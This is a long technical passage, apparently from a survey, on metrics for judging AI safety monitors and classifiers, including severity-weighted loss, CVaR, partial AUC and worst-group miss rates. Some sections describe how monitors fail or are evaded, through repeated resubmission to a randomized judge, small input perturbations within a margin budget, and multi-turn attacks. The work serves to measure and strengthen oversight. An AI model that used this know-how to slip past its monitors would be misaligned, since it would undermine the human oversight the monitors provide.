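The numbers differ widely, but each measure either ranks the monitors in the same order as the miss rate or ties them. A tail metric adds information beyond the miss rate only if the losses take more than two values, or if the uncertainty set does something other than move weight freely onto the errors.

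### Weighting misses by severity

The most direct change is to give each harmful item a severity and count that as the loss if the monitor misses it. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports detection rates on 100 harmful prompt-response pairs in each of 11 harm categories. Averaged over the categories, the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b missed 6.5 percent and the dedicated monitor Granite Guardian 3.3 missed 6.9 percent, so a 0/1 loss hardly separates them. But gpt-oss-120b missed 6.6 percent of self-harm items, while Granite Guardian missed 19 percent. On hate speech, gpt-oss-120b did worse, missing 25.4 percent against 17 percent, though that difference could be noise. An operator whose users are mostly teenagers would probably prefer gpt-oss-120b.

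*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, shows how to include severity in an average. A judge model scores each harmful response for completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the resources needed, and how far it goes beyond public sources, with up to 25 points for each. A query the tested model does not comply with scores zero. The same approach works for a monitor, whose mean loss is then the miss rate times the average severity of the misses.

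*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on a coarser, four-level scale that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. When they failed, models trained to give safe answers tended to produce less severe content than models trained to refuse.

In the following example, two monitors each miss 40 of 1,000 harmful items.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
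| Minor misses (loss 1) | 20 | 30 |
| Serious misses (loss 10) | 20 | 9 |
| Catastrophic misses (loss 100) | 0 | 1 |
| Miss rate | 4% | 4% |
| Mean loss | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 10 | 19 |

Both monitors have the same miss rate and mean loss. The worst 1 percent is ten items. For A these are all serious misses, so CVaR is 10. For B they are the catastrophic miss and nine serious ones, so CVaR is (100 + 90) ÷ 10 = 19. With 0/1 losses, CVaR would be 1 for both.

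The cost of this approach is that someone has to defend the numbers 1, 10 and 100.

### Using the score instead of the verdict

A monitor's score is graded, so using it to define the loss avoids labeling severity. If the score is a probability p that the item is harmful, the log loss on a harmful item is −log p. With a threshold of 0.5, harmful items with p = 0.4 and p = 0.001 are both misses, but their log losses are 0.9 and 6.9.

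The drawback of log loss is that it measures the monitor's confidence rather than the decisions that determine harm. Suppose a monitor gives five of 100 harmful items a 0.001 probability of being harmful and catches the rest. CVaR of the log loss at α = 0.05 is 6.9. If the developer rescales the scores so that those five get a probability of 0.3 and no item crosses the threshold, CVaR falls to 1.2, but the monitor still misses the same five items.

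In practice, too, better-calibrated confidence does not always come with better decisions. In *Safety-Flag*, dedicated moderation models had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for general-purpose models, and raised fewer false alarms. But the dedicated models include Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which had the high miss rates given above.

Hu and colleagues found a related problem in training. They prove that, with an unrestricted family of classifiers and full knowledge of the data distribution, minimizing the worst-case log loss over a divergence ball leads to the same decisions as ordinary training. With finite data and two classes, this robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments, it gave a higher average error rate than ordinary training on all eight data sets, though on one the difference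 was only 0.1 percentage points.

There is a better justification for using a margin, meaning the distance between an item and the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, keep the 0/1 loss but change the uncertainty set. Instead of reweighting the test items, an attacker may alter them, as long as the average alteration per item is at most ε. They prove that the worst-case error rate is at most ρ exactly when

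ρ × (average of the smallest share ρ of the margins) ≥ ε.

The average in brackets is CVaR again, applied to margins, where small values are the bad ones.

Two monitors with the same miss rate on the original items can differ in how hard they are to attack. Suppose monitors C and D each miss two of 100 harmful items, so those two have a margin of zero. The next smallest margins are 1, 1 and 2 for C, while the next smallest for D is 4. An attacker with ε = 0.04 has a total budget of 4 across the 100 items. That is enough to cause three more misses by C but only one more by D, which raises their miss rates to 5 percent and 3 percent.

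This approach needs a distance that reflects what is easy for an attacker to change. For a linear probe, the margin in activation space is the distance of the score from the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. But attackers edit text, not activations, and a small change in wording might move the activations a long way. So the margin can be calculated exactly but may be a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes.

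### Monitors that do not always give the same verdict

A language model judge that samples its answers can flag an item on one run and pass it on the next. The loss for an item can then be the probability of a miss, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

Zhai and colleagues give an example with five deterministic models, each 90 percent accurate, no two of which misclassify the same item. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If the system instead picks one of the five at random for each item, half of the items have an error probability of 0.2 and the other half have zero. The average accuracy is still 90 percent, but CVaR falls to 0.2. More generally, a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

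They also train such ensembles by giving more weight to the items that earlier models got wrong. On four data sets, the ensembles had a lower CVaR than a single model when α was small, but they were less accurate on most items.

Whether this makes a monitor safer depends on whether an attacker can try again. Zhai and colleagues warn that people could exploit a randomized model by using it repeatedly, as when someone resubmits a credit card application until it is approved. Suppose all the items in the example are harmful prompts. A single model lets 10 percent of them through, however often the attacker repeats them. With random choice, half of the prompts have a 20 percent chance of getting through on each attempt. Each of these has an 89 percent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, so about 45 percent of all the prompts do. Random choice therefore improves the measure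 of tail risk while letting a persistent attacker get more than four times as many prompts through.

A majority vote of the five models would classify every item in the example correctly, so choosing a model at random makes sense mainly when running all five on each item takes too much compute.

Repeated runs are still useful for measurement because they separate items that a judge always misses from those it misses occasionally. But five runs per item, as in *BELLS-O*, are too few to estimate the tail of the miss probabilities. If every item had a true miss probability of 0.2, the true CVaR would be 0.2 at any α. CVaR calculated from the observed share of misses in five runs would be about 0.63 at α = 0.05, because the worst 5% of items would be those missed most often by chance.

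### Restricting how the mix can change

The collapse for divergence balls depends on a very flexible worst case, in which the weights can move onto the errors and nothing else. Hu and colleagues propose to limit that freedom. The evaluator sorts the items into categories and assumes that the share of each category may change but the mix of items within it does not. Giving more weight to a missed item then means giving more weight to the items the monitor caught in the same category. For a chi-square ball of small radius δ, the worst-case error is

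e + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rates across categories),

where larger categories count for more in the standard deviation.

If harmful items fall into four equally common categories, a monitor that misses 4 percent of the items in each has a worst-case miss rate of 4 percent at any radius. A monitor that misses 16 percent in one category and none in the other three also has an average miss rate of 4 percent, but its standard deviation across categories is 6.9 percentage points, and its worst-case miss rate at δ = 0.5 is 8.9 percent. The worst-case rates differ even though every loss is still 0 or 1.

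Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers to minimize this kind of worst-case error, using the KL divergence. On a set of census records, with the two classes as categories, the worst-case error fell from 30.4 to 19.1 percent, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3 to 18.7 percent. On a set of satellite images, the ordinary error rate rose by seven points and the worst-case error did not improve.

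The evaluator has to supply the categories, and the measure does not account for changes within them. If attackers find a new wording for the same kind of request, the category shares may stay the same while the miss rate rises. A simpler way to use the same categories is to compare the average loss in each.

### Defining the loss for the whole system

So far the loss has depended only on the item and the monitor, but the resulting harm also depends on the system around them. Suppose a language model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts by itself and answers the other 50. Monitor E catches 900 of the prompts, but only 20 of the 50 that the model would answer. Monitor F catches 700, including 40 of the 50. F misses 30 percent of the prompts and E misses 10 percent, but F lets through only 10 harmful answers, compared with 30 for E.

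Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, offer a general way to handle this. They assign each outcome one score for safety and another for progress with the system's task, and they define three averages:

- Safety Gain: how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual Hazard: how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose model makes no errors.
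- Availability Cost: how much task performance the monitor takes away.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system, which in the example is 50 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, or 0.05. Monitor E has a Safety Gain of 0.02 and a Residual Hazard of 0.03, and monitor F has 0.04 and 0.01. If every model error counts equally and the scores are 0 or 1, the three metrics are the detection rate, the miss rate and the false alarm rate, each multiplied by a constant.

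Guerin and colleagues object to treating all errors alike. Misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is much less dangerous than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit. To show how much the choice of loss matters, they ran 53 simulations of a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that could trigger an emergency stop. When they scored the monitor by whether it caught the detector's errors, it had a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of only 0.065. When they counted accidents instead, they found that it prevented only half of the collisions and cut the car's running time by 80 percentage points.

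In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. Rejecting a safe site could cause harm, because there might not be another one nearby. Treating false alarms as an inconvenience, as is usual, therefore overstated the monitor's benefit.

*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) applies the three metrics to monitors of language models. Availability Cost can be substantial in other fields too. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a combination of monitors for an aircraft landing system correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an Availability Cost of about 0.3.

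Even a correct alarm can cause a loss. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested input filters together with the language model behind them. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98 percent of harmful medical queries, but their standard refusal also replaced refusals that the model would have tailored to the question. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 percent of harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 percent.

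The three metrics of Guerin and colleagues are averages, so, like a mean loss, they can hide a rare disaster. However, the hazard that remains on each item is a graded loss, so an evaluator can report its CVaR alongside its mean. Guerin and colleagues stress that the result applies only to the model and setting tested. For example, if a new version of the model refuses less, the Residual Hazard rises even though the monitor has not changed.

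### Are severity scales arbitrary?

A sceptic could say that nobody can measure whether one miss is 100 times as bad as another, so whoever writes the scale decides which monitor ranks highest. This is a serious problem for scales designed for labelling. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates potential harm from 1 to 7, where 7 includes death and 2 includes a brief inconvenience. The order is sensible, but an evaluator who used these numbers as losses would count a death as only 3.5 times as bad as a brief inconvenience.

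A 0/1 loss is also a severity scale. It treats every miss as equally bad, which is harder to defend than most alternatives. It also depends on judgements about what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined a moderation model's errors and found that many of its apparent misses had questionable labels. These misses included personal accounts of injuries and a question about how to avoid getting drawn into illegal gambling.

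Some comparisons need only the order of the severity levels. If one monitor has at least as many misses as another at or above every level, then no scale that respects the order can favor it by the mean or by CVaR. Even when neither monitor meets this condition, the exact numbers may not matter. In the example of monitors A and B, CVaR at α = 0.01 is higher for B whenever a catastrophic miss counts for more than a serious one. At α = 0.02 both monitors have a CVaR of 10, and B is worse only if a catastrophic miss counts for more than 100, which is ten times as much as a serious one. An evaluator can report that break-even value. People may well disagree about whether a catastrophic miss is more than ten times as bad as a serious one, but that is a much narrower question than what the whole scale should be.

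Disagreement about individual labels seems harder to deal with. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), some pairs of automated safety judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 or 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Trends averaged over many samples were still broadly consistent between judges. This consistency is less reassuring for CVaR, because a single wrong label can change it a great deal. However, several people can check the few items in its tail by hand. It would also help to fix the scale before testing and to publish the number of misses at each level, so that readers who reject the scale can apply their own.

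## Measuring detection when false alarms must be rare

The threshold determines which items are misses, however an evaluator grades them. Operators usually choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate, and then accept the resulting detection rate. The most direct metric follows this procedure by fixing the false alarm rate and measuring the detection rate.

### Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate

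The detection rate at a false alarm rate f is the share of harmful test items that score above a threshold τ, where τ is set so that a share f of the harmless test items score above it. Common choices for f are 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. In the million-item service, these rates would produce about 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 false alarms a day, so only the lowest is realistic if people review every alarm.

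The higher false alarm rates suit a first stage that passes its alarms to a monitor that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, and the whole system flags 0.05 percent. It makes sense to judge that probe at a false alarm rate near 5 percent and the whole system at a rate near 0.05 percent.

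Two monitors can have the same AUROC but detect very different shares of harmful items when false alarms must be rare. In a hypothetical example, monitor A scores 60 percent of harmful items above every harmless item and scores the other 40 percent like ordinary harmless items. Monitor B scores all harmful items like the top 40 percent of harmless ones.

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80. For A, 60 percent of harmful items are in the top group and always score higher than a random harmless item. The rest score higher half the time, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. For B, the bottom 60 percent of harmless items always score lower than a random harmful item, and the rest score lower half the time, which gives the same sum.

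The detection rate of A is 0.6 + 0.4f. That of B is f/0.4 until it reaches 100 percent at f = 0.4.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.04% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

With 100 harmful items a day and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, A catches 60 a day and B catches one every four days. B catches more than A only at false alarm rates above about 29 percent, where few operators would run a monitor.

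Real probes show milder versions of this gap. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a probe with an AUROC above 0.998 that, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, missed 4 percent of deceptive responses on one data set. In their own tests, updating the monitored model raised the false alarm rate from 1.01 to 15.12 percent at the same threshold, while no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

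The metric requires finely graded scores. A judge that answers only yes or no has a single operating point, so the evaluator has to move the other monitor's threshold to match it. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and the selected probe both missed 8.6 percent of short attacks, but the judge raised fewer false alarms on ordinary short prompts, so it was better on that pair of test sets. If the judge had missed more attacks than the probe, the evaluator would have had to move the probe's threshold before deciding which was better.

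### The ROC curve on logarithmic axes

An evaluator who does not want to choose a single false alarm rate can show the whole ROC curve. On a linear axis, however, all false alarm rates below 1 percent occupy only 1 percent of the width. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is as easy to read as the range from 10 to 100 percent.

The two monitors look clearly different when both axes are logarithmic. Monitor A's curve is almost flat at 60 percent, while monitor B's is a straight rising line, parallel to the line for random scores and only a factor of 2.5 above it.

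Researchers who study privacy attacks on machine learning models use such plots because rare successes matter there too. An attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about the rest is serious, yet its AUROC is about 0.5005. The logarithmic detection axis is less suitable for safety monitors, because detection rates of 90 and 99 percent almost coincide on it. Plotting the miss rate on a logarithmic scale instead separates them, since the corresponding miss rates of 10 and 1 percent differ by a factor of ten. The far left of either plot is unreliable when the test set is small. With 1,000 harmless items, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is a single item.

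### Partial AUC

Partial AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates up to a maximum β. Write D(u) for the detection rate at false alarm rate u. Then

pAUC(β) = (1/β) ∫₀^β D(u) du.

At β = 0.05, this partial AUC is 0.61 for monitor A and 0.0625 for monitor B, while random scores would get 0.025. At β = 1, it equals the ordinary AUROC. Papers differ on whether to include the factor 1/β. *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) includes it, so a perfect monitor scores 1. *When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) omits it, so a perfect monitor scores β.

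Yao and colleagues also allow a lower limit above zero on the false-alarm rate. Averaging from 0.1 to 5 percent, for example, ignores the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of harmless items. This helps if many of those items are actually harmful but mislabeled. If they are harmless items that resemble harmful ones, it excludes the items that cause false alarms at a strict threshold.

Partial AUC has the same weakness as AUROC, but over a narrower range of false alarm rates. A monitor that detects half of the harmful items at every false alarm rate up to 5 percent has the same partial AUC over that range as one that detects none below 2.5 percent and all of them above. An operator with a firm limit on false alarms should therefore ask for the detection rate at that limit.

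### Why partial AUC looks only at the top harmless items

Suppose n harmless items have distinct scores s₁ > s₂ > … > sₙ, and an item raises an alarm only if it scores above the threshold τ. If the operator allows no false alarms, τ can be no lower than s₁. If the operator allows one, τ can drop to s₂. In general, for any permitted false alarm rate from (j − 1)/n up to but not including j/n, the best threshold is sⱼ, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items that score above sⱼ.

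The ROC curve is therefore a staircase, and each harmless item supplies one strip of width 1/n. Let β = k/n for a whole number k. The area up to β consists of the first k strips, which belong to the k highest-scoring harmless items. Dividing the area by β gives

pAUC(β) = (1/k) × Σ over j = 1, …, k of (share of harmful items above sⱼ).

Normalized partial AUC over false positive rates from 0 to β is the share of pairs in which the harmful item scores higher than the harmless one, when each harmful item is paired with only the highest-scoring fraction β of harmless items.

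Suppose five harmful items score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20, and ten harmless items score 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. At β = 0.2, partial AUC uses only the two highest harmless scores, 0.90 and 0.60. One of the five harmful items scores above 0.90 and three score above 0.60, so partial AUC is (1/5 + 3/5) ÷ 2 = 0.4. The harmful item scores higher in 39 of all 50 harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.78.

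### Partial AUC as CVaR

Suppose one harmful item has score h, and each harmless item with score s has loss ℓ(h − s), where ℓ never increases as the gap h − s grows. Harmless items with higher scores then have losses at least as large as those with lower scores, so the j-th highest-scoring harmless item has the j-th largest loss. The average loss against the top k harmless items is therefore the average of the k largest losses, which is CVaR over the harmless items at tail fraction β.

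Averaging over the m harmful items gives the loss that a developer can minimize to raise partial AUC:

(1/m) × Σ over harmful items i of CVaR_β of ℓ(hᵢ − s).

Zhu and colleagues prove this identity and use it for training. Finding the highest-scoring harmless items would mean scoring and sorting the whole training set after every update. They avoid this with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which replaces the sorting with a level tᵢ for each harmful item, so they can train on small batches. They also offer a smoother version, based on the KL divergence, that ranges from counting only the highest-scoring harmless item to weighting all harmless items equally.

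The exact count fits the same argument. Let the loss be 1 if the harmless item scores at least as high as the harmful one, and 0 otherwise. CVaR of such losses is min{1, e/β}, as the previous section showed, so

1 − pAUC(β) = average over harmful items of min{1, eᵢ/β},

where eᵢ is the share of harmless items that score at least as high as harmful item i. It is also the lowest false alarm rate at which the monitor can catch that item. In the example, the five values are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. At β = 0.2 the losses are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and their average of 0.6 matches the partial AUC of 0.4.

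Every harmful item thus gets a graded loss without a written severity scale. But the loss reflects how hard the item is to catch, so a missed insult can count for more than a missed weapons request.

A developer can't train on the exact count, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. Training requires a smoother surrogate loss, such as the squared hinge, which is (1 − x)² for a gap x below 1 and zero otherwise. The surrogate depends on the size of the gap as well as the order of the pair, so it also penalizes pairs that are in the right order but close together.

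In the example, the surrogate loss at β = 0.2 is 1.32. If the developer doubles every score, the order of the items, the possible alarms and the exact loss of 0.6 all stay the same. But the surrogate rises to 1.84, and almost half of it now comes from the one harmful item that scored 0.20. The CVaR identity is exact for either loss, but a low surrogate does not guarantee a high partial AUC, so the exact count is the figure to report.

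### Two-way partial AUC

Two-way partial AUC also requires a minimum detection rate, so it covers only the top left corner of the ROC square. If the detection rate must be at least 1 − γ and the false alarm rate at most β, the count compares the lowest-scoring share γ of harmful items with the highest-scoring share β of harmless ones. Dividing the area in the corner by βγ puts the result between 0 and 1. (The formula that Zhu and colleagues print takes the lowest-scoring share α of harmful items, which corresponds to a detection rate of at least 1 − α, although their text gives α.)

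In CVaR terms, one minus this value is the average of min{1, eᵢ/β} over the worst share γ of harmful items. The value therefore depends on both the attacks that are hardest to detect and the harmless items most easily mistaken for attacks.

That makes it useful for comparing strong monitors, but not weak ones. With a minimum detection rate of 80 percent and a maximum false alarm rate of 5 percent, monitors A and B both score zero, even though A detects up to 62 percent of attacks within that false alarm limit and B detects almost none.

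### Matching the metric to the decision

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) choose metrics based on whether the evaluator already knows the threshold and whether a quota caps the number of alarms.

| | No cap on alarms | Capped number of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit | Precision or detection rate among the top K items |
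| Threshold not yet known | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |

They also used a language model to help survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the three, although it is appropriate only when a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

Net benefit lets the operator state that cost openly. If one false alarm cancels out a share w of the benefit of one detection, then, with detection rate d and base rate b,

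net benefit = d·b − f·(1 − b)·w.

When scores are well-calibrated probabilities, w also determines the best threshold, τ. An alarm on an item with probability p of being harmful is worth raising when p > (1 − p)·w, so w = τ/(1 − τ). An operator who would accept up to 99 false alarms for each detection should set τ at 0.01.

In the million-item service, monitor A at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent raises about 17 false alarms per detection. Monitor B raises about 4,000 per detection at every threshold up to a false alarm rate of 40 percent. An operator who accepts at most 100 false alarms per detection should use A, and would do better with no monitor than with B.

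The weights that Kramár and colleagues use have a similar purpose but apply to rates. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of misses. At the million-item service's base rate, one point is about 10,000 false alarms and ten points are 10 misses, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If harm were ten times rarer, one miss would count as much as about 10,000. Net benefit avoids this dependence on the base rate because the operator directly sets how many false alarms equal one miss.

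When a team can review only K alarms a day, a cap on the number of alarms describes its limit better than a false alarm rate does. The matching metric is the detection rate at K, the share of all harmful items that are among the K highest-scoring items. Precision among those K items ranks monitors in the same order on a given test set, because both metrics count the same harmful items. Precision divides that count by K, and the detection rate divides it by the total number of harmful items, which is the same for every monitor. When harm is rare, the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is nearly the same metric, since almost all alarms are false and a rate of 0.1 percent on a million items means about 1,000 alarms. The two differ during a wave of attacks, because a fixed threshold raises more alarms while a fixed quota leaves some harmful items out of the queue.

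When neither a quota nor a threshold is settled, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score or log loss, which average the harm from errors over many assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It gives equal weight to every way of dividing a fixed total harm between the two errors, so only 1 percent of its weight goes to cases where a miss is at least 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Those are the cases that matter for most safety monitors, and log loss gives them more weight. The paper also introduces versions of both scores that average only over a range the operator considers plausible.

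Partial AUC is the expected detection rate for an operator whose limit on false alarms is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and β. This simple interpretation may rarely apply, but it counters Flores and colleagues' objection that attempts to use part of the ROC area have not led to a clear interpretation in terms of decisions.

### Metrics based on precision

If an alarm leads directly to a penalty, the operator may care most that alarms are correct. The detection rate at a fixed precision, which many papers call recall at precision P, is measured at the lowest threshold where a share P of the alarms are correct.

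Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, measured the detection rate at fixed precision for a deployed model that identifies risky accounts on the social media platform Xiaohongshu. They compared it with a model that had the same starting point and labelled examples but no extra training on the platform's policies. The extra training raised the detection rate from 56.2 to 71.3 percent at 95 percent precision, but by only 1.3 points at 90 percent precision. Accuracy was almost equal, at 84.0 percent without the extra training and 83.5 percent with it. The thresholds came from the same 1,000 accounts as the results, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

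Rescaling scores without changing their order affects neither this metric nor the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Wu and colleagues reduced their models' calibration error by a factor of three to six in this way, without changing any operating point.

The disadvantage is that precision depends on the base rate. Of the 1,000 accounts, 596 were risky. A detection rate of 71.3 percent is 425 of those accounts, so at 95 percent precision there are about 22 false alarms among the other 404, a false alarm rate of about 5.5 percent. At the base rate of the million-item service, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.1 percent. A detection rate at a fixed precision therefore means little outside the service where it was measured.

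The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all detection rates. Many authors recommend it over AUROC whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this reasoning is wrong. Let t be the score of a random harmful item, f(t) the false alarm rate with the threshold at t, and a(t) the share of all items that raise an alarm there. Then

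AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b)·E[f(t)/a(t)].

The second line follows because (1 − b)·f(t)/a(t) is the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. Both metrics therefore average the same false alarm rates, but AUPRC divides each rate by the share of items that raise an alarm, which gives high thresholds more weight.

McDermott and colleagues also consider a harmful item ranked just below a harmless one. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount regardless of their scores, but raises AUPRC more when the scores are high. AUPRC therefore suits cases where false alarms matter most. When misses matter most, the metric should favor corrections among low scores, whatever the base rate.

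AUPRC can still be a sensible choice for a monitor with a tight limit on false alarms. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, it is about 0.60 for monitor A and 0.00025 for monitor B. This reflects their practical difference far better than AUROC, which is 0.80 for both. But AUPRC has a bias that matters when types of harm differ in frequency. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues with two groups at base rates of 5 and 1 percent, optimizing AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the more common group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the rarer group. Their results on real data were mixed when the groups had similar base rates. A developer who selects monitors by AUPRC could end up with one that detects insults well but misses many of the rarer weapons requests. The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is easier to explain and, with a single threshold for all items,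 counts every harmful item equally.

### Published rates for production monitors

Developers have begun to publish both false alarm rates and miss rates for monitors they run or offer. Ant Group's *SingProbe* is a family of probes for 29 open models. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false alarm rates on five everyday data sets and F1 scores on separate safety benchmarks. Since precision can't exceed 1, an F1 of F implies a detection rate of at least F/(2 − F). For the probe on the model Ling-3.0-flash, the average F1 of 0.867 on harmful queries implies an average detection rate of at least about 77 percent.

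| Source | Monitor | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1%, public chat logs | About 98.6%, recorded attacks by human testers |
| Kramár and colleagues | Selected probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7%, ordinary short prompts | 91.4%, short cyberattack requests |
| Kramár and colleagues | Probe design from an automated search | 0.1%, ordinary short prompts | 90.3%, short cyberattack requests |
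| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Probe on Ling-3.0-flash | 0.08%, everyday queries | At least 77%, six safety benchmarks |

These figures suggest that a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent on ordinary traffic is achievable with a useful detection rate on straightforward attacks. They cannot be used to rank the monitors, because each developer tested on different harmful and harmless items. The probe from the automated search had a lower false alarm rate than the selected probe and missed only slightly more short attacks, but it missed 32 percent of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 26 percent for the selected probe.

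The false alarm rates depend just as much on the choice of harmless items. The 0.08 percent for *SingProbe* is an average over five sets. The rate was zero on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks, and 0.25 percent on a set of general instructions. The report calls these rates "apparent" because nobody checked every item, and some alarms may be correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their text classifiers did, even when both were set to the same rate on the public chat logs.

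Their full system flagged 0.05 percent of a month's real traffic. This figure counts all flags, correct or not, so it is practically an upper limit on the false alarm rate. An earlier version of Anthropic's system had flagged 0.38 percent. Flag rates also differ between two kinds of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two other systems to flag 0.1 percent of the public chat logs, and on production traffic they flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent.

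## Finding the worst category or subpopulation

A monitor can have a good detection rate at a strict false alarm rate and still miss most items of one kind. To find such a weakness, an evaluator can sort the harmful test items into named groups, such as harm categories, languages or domains, and calculate a miss rate for each group at the operator's threshold. The worst-group miss rate is the highest of these:

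worst-group miss rate = max over groups g of (missed items in g ÷ all harmful items in g).

Suppose the harmful items fall into ten equally common categories, with miss rates of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 12 and 30 percent. The average miss rate is 6 percent and the worst-group miss rate is 30 percent.

The maximum depends only on the worst category, so it would still be 30 percent if the second-worst category's miss rate rose from 12 to 29 percent. An alternative is the highest average miss rate over any subpopulation that contains at least a fraction α of the harmful items. At α = 0.2, this subpopulation is the two worst categories combined, with a miss rate of (30 + 12) ÷ 2 = 21 percent.

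### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this second metric for any set of features Z, which may be categories, continuous quantities such as prompt length, or both. Let P be the distribution of Z in the test data. A distribution Q is a subpopulation of size at least α if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some other distribution Q′.

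In words, we can split the test population into a part that looks like Q and a remainder. The remainder can't contain a negative number of items, so Q gives no feature value more than 1/α times its original weight. Conversely, any Q that respects this cap leaves a valid remainder. This is the same cap on the density ratio as in the dual form of CVaR, so the worst average loss is

W_α = CVaR_α of μ(Z), where μ(Z) = E[loss | Z].

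For 0/1 losses on harmful items, μ(Z) is the miss rate among items with features Z. In the example, CVaR at α = 0.2 puts half the weight on each of the two worst categories, which again gives 21 percent.

As in the category reweighting of Hu and colleagues, a missed item can gain weight only together with the caught items that share its features, so the metric is not just the error rate divided by α. Free reweighting of single items would give 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 percent at α = 0.2. This matches the worst category's miss rate only by coincidence, since at α = 0.1 free reweighting gives 60 percent and reweighting by category gives 30. At α = 0.2, a monitor that misses 6 percent in every category also gets 30 percent under free reweighting, but only 6 percent under reweighting by category.

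Group size affects W_α but not the worst-group miss rate. If the worst category contained 1 percent of the harmful items and the other nine contained 11 percent each, the worst-group miss rate would still be 30 percent, while W_α at α = 0.2 would fall to about 10 percent. An operator who worries about a rare but grave category, such as biological weapons, should therefore name it and report its miss rate separately. W_α is more useful for combinations of features that nobody thought to name.

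### Choosing the features

Adding features never lowers W_α, because the finer features can still describe every subpopulation that the coarser ones could. Suppose half the items in each of the ten categories are in English and the monitor misses none of them. Its miss rate on the other half is then twice the category's average, so the categories split into ten groups with no misses and ten with miss rates of 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 10, 24 and 60 percent. The worst fifth of the items now consists of the four groups with the highest miss rates, which average (60 + 24 + 10 + 6) ÷ 4 = 25 percent.

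| Features that define the subpopulations | Worst average miss rate at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Harm category | 21% |
| Harm category and language | 25% |
| The result on each single item | 30% |

The monitor is the same in every row, so a figure for the worst subpopulation means little unless the evaluator also states the features. If Z is the whole text of a prompt and the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same text, μ(Z) can only be 0 or 1, and the metric again reduces to the error rate.

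It seems sensible to include a feature if the mix of its values could change between testing and deployment. Language, harm category, conversation length and attack method qualify, since a product launch in a new country or a popular jailbreak could shift any of them within days. Features that depend on the monitor's own score or verdict are unsuitable, because the worst-case subpopulation could then be selected directly for errors. The amount of data also limits the choice of features, since μ(Z) is hard to estimate when few test items have similar features.

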